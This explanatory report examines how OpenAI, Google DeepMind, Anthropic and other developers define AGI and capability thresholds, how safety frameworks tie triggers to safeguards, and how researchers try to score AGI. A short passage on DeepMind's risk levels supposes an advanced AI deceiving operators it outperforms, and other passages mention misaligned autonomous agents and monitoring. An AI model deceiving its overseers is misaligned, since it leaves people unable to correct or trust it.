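# How AI developers define AGI thresholds, and whether self-defined thresholds should trigger safety requirements

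## What is an AGI threshold, and what can depend on it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and each defines success differently. An AGI threshold is the point at which a given definition of AGI counts as met. Since 2018, developers have tied promises, and in one case a very large contract, to that point. They have also set narrower thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, with rules that require them to handle a model more carefully once it reaches one. Companies usually write the thresholds that bind them.

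By OpenAI's account, a single model met thresholds of both sorts in September 2026. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His statement triggered no safety duty. When a reporter asked whether it was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that no contractual provision depended on the term any longer and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Two days before the release, OpenAI had announced that Astra also met a much narrower threshold, for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Because of that finding, the company delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and kept the most advanced hacking abilities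 for a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) also attributes the added protections to the cybersecurity level, without mentioning AGI.

The difference came from the rules attached to each threshold. OpenAI had already committed to safeguards for any model this good at hacking, even one still in development. But in April, Microsoft and OpenAI had dropped the contract terms that gave an AGI finding legal weight.

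### The basic terms

*AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the common definition: a hypothetical system at least as capable as people in the vast majority of mental tasks. Anyone using such a definition must decide how wide the range of tasks is, which people to compare the system with, and how much better than them it must be. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires an AGI to outperform humans in general at "most economically valuable work". METR, for its own purposes, requires expert-level performance at non-physical work, including complex projects that last for months. Someone could reasonably say that a model is AGI by one of these definitions but not the other. A few definitions use a financial measure instead of a comparison with people, such as $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people in most or all fields.

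A threshold turns a definition into a cutoff that a model either meets or doesn't. If "most" in OpenAI's charter means more than half, AI reaches the threshold when it outperforms people at just over half of all economically valuable work. But nobody could tell when that happens without first deciding whether to measure work in jobs, hours or wages.

A threshold creates obligations only if it comes with a trigger, a rule that something must happen once a model reaches the threshold. For example, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

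The biology rule relies on a capability threshold, which is a specific dangerous ability that triggers stricter measures. Developers use capability evaluations, which test for a given ability, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's biology evaluations, for instance, include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work at five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The stricter measures are called safeguards, and they limit misuse, theft of the model or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons is a familiar example.

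A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to required measures. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable current models.) The biology rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy the company first issued in December 2023. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes the key part of these frameworks as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a predefined level, the developer responds in a set way. Not every framework works this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison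 of the published policies, finds capability thresholds in nine of them: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42. The frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere put more weight on the risks of particular fields of use.

### Safety, security and alignment measures

"Safety measures" often means everything a developer does to prevent harm. In the narrower sense, safety measures stop people from misusing a model, and they include training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious use, checking who the customers are and banning some of them. Security measures stop people from stealing the model or breaking into the systems that run it, for example by encrypting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or limiting which employees can access them. Alignment measures address how the model itself behaves, including when nobody is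 trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight.

These categories overlap in practice. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running a model, can both block intruders and contain a misbehaving model. OpenAI also treats monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour so that staff can respond, as a category separate from alignment and security.

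Distinguishing between types of safety measures matters because a threshold can require one type and not another. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. At the High level for biology, its guidelines list security controls and safeguards against misuse. At the same level for cybersecurity, they add safeguards against a misaligned model, which must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. For automated AI research (AI doing the work of AI researchers, the capability threshold closest in meaning to AGI), they list only security controls at the High level. A statement that a model "triggered safety measures" therefore doesn't show whether anyone checked how the model behaves when acting on its own.

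### Money, conduct and protection

A contract can make payments or legal rights depend on whether a model reaches a threshold. From 2019 to April 2026, the AGI clause made Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology depend on AGI, under terms that changed form several times. Each side in such a contract stands to lose from a wrong finding about whether the threshold was reached and has lawyers to contest it, so a vague definition is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

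A pledge concerns the company's own conduct. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It is hard to see who could enforce such a promise. The pressure to keep it comes mostly from the company's concern for its reputation, and perhaps from its staff.

When a safety requirement takes effect, the developer must put protective measures in place. The requirement may come from a law or from the company's own framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, so a requirement of the second kind is one the company imposes on itself. The people who benefit are mostly outside the company, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker might otherwise shut down. They are not parties to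 the rule and seldom see the test results that determine whether it applies.

A claim to have reached AGI can bring a company headlines and customers, while a finding of dangerous capability delays its work and reduces its sales. OpenAI, for example, kept a large training run on hold until 28 August 2026, partly because of what it had found about Astra's hacking ability. That month it also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The incentive to avoid such findings is a reason to examine self-defined thresholds more closely when safety depends on them, although it doesn't prove that developers will avoid them, since OpenAI made one about Astra.

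### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger in a contract, pledge or safety policy has five parts. To illustrate them, suppose a power company runs a dam above a town. The company must open the floodgates when the reservoir reaches a level that the company itself chose, and it also takes the measurements.

- The definition settles what "too high" means. The company picks 40 metres at the dam wall.
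- The test is how anyone finds out. A worker reads a gauge on the wall twice a day.
- Somebody decides. The duty engineer looks at the reading and declares either that the water has reached the mark or that the gauge is faulty.
- Something follows. The gates open, by a certain amount and within a certain time.
- Somebody may change the rule. The directors can move the mark to 42 metres, or replace the gauge, or give the engineer's job to someone else.

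Water that leaves through the floodgates never reaches the turbines, so the company would rather keep the gates shut, while the town would rather have them open early. The arrangement can fail the town without anyone lying, because one loose part is enough even if the other four are strict. Two readings a day are too few in a storm that fills the reservoir in six hours. The engineer may want a second reading before acting. If the rule doesn't say how far the gates must open, the company may satisfy it by opening them a hand's breadth. Or the directors may raise the mark during a wet April, with the water at 39 metres, for reasons that look sound.

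There is still a case for leaving the job to the company. Its engineers know the dam and are there at night, and an official who copied the mark from another dam might set it in the wrong place. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can test a model months before anyone outside sees it.

OpenAI's biology rule has the same parts. The 2025 framework defines the threshold as meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, deciding beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. Expert trials and laboratory studies may follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. If a model reaches the threshold, a set of safeguards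 must be ready before release. Changes to the framework also go from the advisory group to the leadership.

OpenAI has been using that last power. By 18 August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing somewhat resembles that of the directors' meeting in the wet April, but a rewrite need not loosen anything, and OpenAI described its intended approach as broader than the existing framework.

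Brockman's statement had hardly any of the five parts. He let each listener decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). No measure depended on the answer.

### How far a threshold is self-defined

A threshold is self-defined if the developer it binds decides the wording, the test or the finding. It can be more or less self-defined, since the developer may control anywhere from one to all five of its parts. The 40-metre threshold would still be partly self-defined if a regulator fixed the mark but the company read its own gauge, or if an inspector read the gauge but the directors could move the mark.

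The power to change the rule gives the most control, because whoever has it can rewrite all the other parts. Outsiders can see such a change if the company has to publish it, but control of the test is harder for them to see. What testers find depends partly on how much effort they put into drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A company could therefore influence the finding through the time and tools it gives its testers, without changing its definition.

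OpenAI's framework is close to fully self-defined. Outsiders take part largely at the company's invitation. OpenAI commits to bringing in independent evaluators if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". No public authority in the United States or the European Union had to clear Astra before its release. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's own classification remained the binding one.

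Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", the government's category for the most capable models. The developer controls neither the test nor the decision. But taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no compulsory licensing or clearance before release, so a developer whose model is covered can still decide what to do next.

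## How do the leading developers define AGI?

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, says he didn't know of Gubrud's paper.

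The book, published in 2007, described AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve unfamiliar ones. This description doesn't compare AI with people, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point", as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed a "nutcase". A small group of researchers used the term for what they hoped to build, while most of the field worked on narrower problems. No contract or safety policy yet depended on a threshold for general intelligence.

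The companies that later took up the term mostly defined it by comparison with people. They disagree about which people to compare AI with, on which tasks, and how well it must perform relative to them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The charter contains no test for this and names no judge, so whether a system qualifies depends on how one interprets the definition.

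"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that does excellent work only while a person guides every step. OpenAI didn't specify how long the system would have to work alone. Independence is not always a strength. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's main paper on the subject, counts knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that a general system needs.

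To "outperform" humans, an AI must do better than match them, but the charter doesn't specify which humans. An AI that reads X-rays only better than the average adult is of little use, so the natural comparison is with radiologists, but that could mean the typical radiologist or the best. Morris and colleagues put the charter's definition at a level where AI does at least as well as 99% of people with the relevant skill. They don't explain why, and a reader who took "humans" to mean typical workers would put it much lower.

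Deciding whether AI can do "most" economically valuable work requires a way to measure work, and measuring it by economic value gives a result that changes over time. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a related point in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can change all of these. If AI learns to translate as well as professionals do, and the price of a translation falls by 90%, translation becomes a much smaller part of the economy as measured by wages, so AI's mastery of it counts for less. The work that people still do then makes up more of the total, and the threshold moves further away as AI approaches it. Measuring value in a fixed base year would solve this, but OpenAI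 didn't specify one.

Taken literally, "work" in OpenAI's definition includes physical jobs such as roofing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such jobs, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. But OpenAI wrote the definition three years before that, so the closure is weak evidence of what it meant. Morris and colleagues also object that AI produces economic value only once somebody uses it. A system might be able to draft contracts as well as any solicitor but be legally barred from doing so. They would still count that ability towards AGI, because they want the definition to depend on what a system could do.

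The only number in the charter concerns a forecast. OpenAI pledged to help a rival that came close to AGI first, and the pledge would typically apply once that rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", before anyone had met the charter's definition of AGI.

OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In response, Johnson asked, among other things, which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

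In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale with five levels of AI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them, from a document that Bloomberg reproduced, as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to PYMNTS's summary of Bloomberg's report, reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents can spend several days acting for a user, innovators develop new ideas, and AI at the top level can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI thought it was on the first level and approaching the second.

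Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on this scale. None of the levels is defined as the point where AGI begins. Most also lack a standard of quality, so an agent that worked for a week and did everything badly could still meet the description of its level. Quartz reported that OpenAI's executives wrote the levels and could change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

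By early 2025, OpenAI had stopped describing AGI as a single moment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from that March, said the company had once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world, but now saw the first AGI as "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasoned that if progress is gradual, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. It contrasted this approach with its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, which it now considered outsized caution.

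The Decoder said the new view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of its history, saying that its staged release of GPT-2 was already a way of learning step by step. OpenAI still used the concept of AGI, predicting in the same post that AGI would begin to transform the world within a few years. But it offered no way of identifying that point, and its argument gives readers less reason to look for it.

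Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since distanced himself from the word. In the summer of 2025 he called it "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, before Brockman's statement about Astra, Altman told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also thought that it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman's description but told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

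OpenAI's official documents are less dismissive. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles, and The Decoder read their central premise as a choice about who will hold power over superintelligence. In its June policy agenda, though, OpenAI (2026) repeated that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The mission therefore still depends on a term that the chief executive calls irrelevant and that Brockman called a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler).

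### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's scheme is much more detailed. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and related ideas, and noticed that some covered the range of a system's abilities but not how good it was at them. So they made a grid that rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they can do that well.

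| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
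| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, one would compare an AI's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A Competent AGI would match the median skilled adult at most of these tasks and might be far better at some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics.

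"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, leaves consciousness out of its definition because there is no agreed way to test for it, and it doesn't require a body. A system could still qualify if it reached its answers by methods completely unlike a human's.

"Levels of AGI" places most earlier definitions, including that of its co-author Shane Legg, closest to Competent AGI. It places the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Virtuoso. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, a view the paper places at the lowest AGI level, Emerging.

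Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI already exists. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He treats generality and skill as independent, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow despite its superhuman skill. Developers train these models to predict the next word of a text, and he argues that doing this well takes so much knowledge of the world that a model can then attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics doesn't yet perform well enough if it isn't reliably correct.

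Their own scheme is least complete on generality. They don't list the tasks or settle how many a system must pass. A Competent rating requires the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but when they discuss a future test, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. Requiring 95% of tasks rather than 60% could delay the arrival of AGI, as defined by the test, by years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that the grid makes generality all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

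DeepMind also keeps control of the scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, says the company has documented its levels publicly. But it finds no set procedure for revising them, and the choice of benchmarks and the certification of systems also remain linked to DeepMind.

OpenAI made autonomy part of its definition, whereas Morris and colleagues at DeepMind gave it a separate scale. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy feasible, but people still choose which level to use. By DeepMind's definition, a company could have an AGI and use it only as a consultant that answers questions when asked. It's doubtful whether a system that could work only this way would count as AGI under OpenAI's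 charter.

Morris and colleagues kept the two scales separate partly because the risks depend on both. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills. People can trust an AI consultant too much or be manipulated by it. A fully autonomous agent could be misaligned or concentrate power in a few hands.

Morris and colleagues also attached risks to the performance levels. Below Expert, most of the harm would probably come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI could displace workers in one industry after another, though it would also make fewer mistakes than weaker systems. Concerns about human extinction apply mainly to the top two levels, where an AI might deceive operators whom it outperforms. However, a single level can hide uneven abilities. The researchers warn that a system might become strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, a combination that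 could be dangerous.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and other DeepMind safety researchers chose to prepare for Level 4, which they called "exceptional AGI". This means AI at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind's announcement of the paper described AGI more loosely, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which sounds more like Level 2. Planning for the higher level makes sense because Morris and colleagues expected the worst risks there, but someone who read only the announcement could easily think the safety plan was about a weaker kind of system.

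Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is stricter about breadth. In 2024, he described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). A system that must do "most" tasks can still qualify if it is hopeless at a few, but under Hassabis's definition one lasting weakness, such as an inability to learn from experience, may disqualify it. Hassabis has also asked whether an AI that knew only what Einstein knew could have come up with general relativity. Almost no human could have done so, which suggests that he is comparing AI with the greatest human achievements as well as with ordinary human ability.

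Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think that defining AGI by comparison with people is a mistake. They argue that human beings are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer. They would rather aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important. Hassabis has answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of any of these. They are probably right about that, but it doesn't settle much about thresholds, because AI can be measured against people whether or not human intelligence is general.

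In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They divide intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. On a legal task, Morris and colleagues would compare an AI with lawyers. The new sample would contain few lawyers, so it sets a lower bar in specialised fields. But the new scheme is more demanding in another respect, because reporting each faculty separately prevents strength in nine from hiding a weakness in the tenth. Burnell and colleagues don't name a score at which a system becomes AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

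DeepMind and its parent company Google have thus endorsed several different thresholds for AGI. An early chatbot meets the lowest, while the highest might require a system as capable as Einstein.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers not to use the term. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he called AGI imprecise and complained of its science-fiction baggage and hype. He wrote about "powerful AI" instead, and gave a list of what he meant:

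- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
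- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarized powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list is more concrete than OpenAI's definition, and parts of it, such as whether a model can use a mouse, would be easy to check. It also sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Nobel Prize winners are much rarer than one scientist in a hundred, so powerful AI would fall near the top of DeepMind's scale, between Virtuoso and Superhuman.

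The number of copies depends on how many chips a company has, as well as on the model, so the same model could count as powerful AI at a large company but not at a small one. Counting copies makes sense for predicting how much AI will change the world, because a single genius can do less than many. It would be awkward in a rule about how carefully to handle a particular model.

Amodei named no test and didn't explain which fields are "relevant". He meant the list to describe the kind of AI whose possible benefits for medicine and poor countries he went on to discuss, not to serve as a rule. Anthropic used a similar list in March 2025, when it advised the US government on AI policy, and predicted that such systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In that version, AI only had to match Nobel Prize winners, not surpass them.

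### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would try to build general intelligence, but said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite the remark when they argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing about "personal superintelligence", AI that would know its users well and help them achieve their own goals. He described at some length what people would do with it, but didn't say how capable an AI must be to qualify.

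Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested in February 2025 that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10%, and METR lists this among the definitions based on effects. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used another economic measure, the $100 billion in profits. Statisticians already measure growth, but it is a poor guide to what any one model can do. Hospitals and building firms might take a decade to adopt an excellent model, and growth would stay low in the meantime.

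Mustafa Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI. In 2023, before he joined the company, he proposed a test for "artificial capable intelligence", a level short of AGI. The tester would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million over several months. Morris and colleagues liked the emphasis on complex real-world tasks but worried that rewarding only profit might encourage bad behaviour. Since November 2025 Suleyman has spoken of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He defines its purpose more clearly than the capabilities it must have.

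Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, suggested in April 2024 that AGI would probably arrive within two years if it means AI smarter than the smartest human. AI that outperformed every human across a wide range of tasks would already count as superintelligence on DeepMind's scale.

Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek describes itself in a profile as dedicated to making AGI a reality, but does not define AGI there. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a system with general human-level cognitive abilities. He called it a starting point on the way to superintelligence, which would surpass people and be able to improve itself.

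So the change in vocabulary hasn't produced a clearer threshold. Morris and colleagues define superintelligence by performance, Wu adds self-improvement, and Zuckerberg and Suleyman mainly describe its purpose. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had built superintelligence, even if their systems had little in common.

The table below compares the main definitions. "Nobody named" means the definition doesn't specify who decides whether a system meets it.

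| Developer | Yardstick | Comparison group | Required level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (charter, 2018) | Economically valuable work | "Humans", not further specified | Better at most of it, and highly autonomous | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind (Levels of AGI, 2023) | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Adults with the relevant skill | 50th percentile on most tasks for Competent AGI, 99th for "exceptional AGI" | Nobody named; DeepMind controls revisions |
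| Google DeepMind (Hassabis, 2024) | Cognitive tasks | People in general | Able to do pretty much any of them | Nobody named |
| Anthropic (Amodei's "powerful AI", 2024) | Intellectual and computer-based work, plus speed and number of copies | Nobel Prize winners | Smarter in most relevant fields | Nobody named |
| Meta (Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", 2025) | Help with users' own goals | None | None given | Nobody named |
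| Microsoft (Nadella, 2025) | Economic growth | None | 10% | Nobody named |
| xAI (Musk, 2024) | Being "smarter", not further specified | The smartest human | Smarter | Nobody named |
| DeepSeek | None given | None | None given | Nobody named |
| Alibaba (Wu, 2025) | General cognitive abilities | People in general | Human level | Nobody named |

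## Can anyone measure when AGI has been reached?

Researchers can measure many of an AI system's capabilities, but to measure whether it has reached AGI, they must first settle the points its definition leaves open. Several groups have tried to do this since 2025. Their tests lead to different conclusions about the same models, and the result of a single test can change depending on how the tester sets up the model.

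### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results by studying which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as recalling the gist of a story at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some extent.

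Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and divided that 10% among narrower abilities. Within on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction 2%, working out what other people believe 2%, planning 1%, and adapting to unstated rules 1%. A grader tests the AI on each narrower ability, decides how much credit it has earned, and counts it as AGI if the total is 100%.

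| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
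| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple arithmetic quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

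Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they couldn't retain what they learned from one conversation to the next. GPT-5 also scored zero on some narrower abilities, including visual reasoning and avoiding invented facts, though it got full marks in mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. If knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing counted for 20% each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74%. The weights can affect whether a model passes unless the pass mark is 100%, which requires full marks on every ability under any weighting.

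But 100% is a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and many graduates lack some of those skills, such as keeping a beat. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%. They recommend publishing all ten scores. That is a good way to describe a model, but a contract that depended on the ten scores would still need a rule for turning them into a yes or no.

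The method relies on human graders instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and lets testers use better tasks as they appear. But two careful graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, which would do little to settle a dispute between two companies with billions of dollars at stake.

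The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and models have improved a lot since GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A single combined index can't show whether the newer models have filled the gaps that held GPT-5 back, such as memory.

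### Google DeepMind's plan for a test

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ten faculties that overlap with this list, but the differences could change whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, and GPT-5 lost 7 points there. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also include metacognition (how well a system monitors and controls its own thinking), which Hendrycks and colleagues don't list separately.

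Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. An independent party audits the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers estimate what percentage of the adults the system beats on each faculty, and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty could be large, because a model can give very different answers when it attempts the same task twice.

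The framework is still a plan, and the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They announced the framework together with a public competition to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests.

The two groups also disagree about what to test. An AI system that saves notes to a file can recall an address it was given the day before, even though the underlying model has learned nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness, and they object similarly to models that search the internet because they can't reliably recall what they know. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that a model will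 then seem to become more intelligent when it is given better software. They also note that a memory test measures only the ability to search if the system can look up the answers, so they want testers to decide which tools to allow in each test and to give human participants the same ones.

For long-term memory storage alone, this disagreement could move a system's AGI score by up to 10 points.

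### Do models have a general intelligence to measure?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe a pattern in test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

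The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five benchmarks in the main analysis, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than a single factor explains in people. This was partly because newer models were better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% when the trend over time was removed.

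Krakauer also compared models of about the same age. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise, after they had all relied on larger models and more data. Models released after September 2024 showed signs of a second factor, separating those that reason at length from those with broad recall, but the evidence came from four models, too few for a statistical test.

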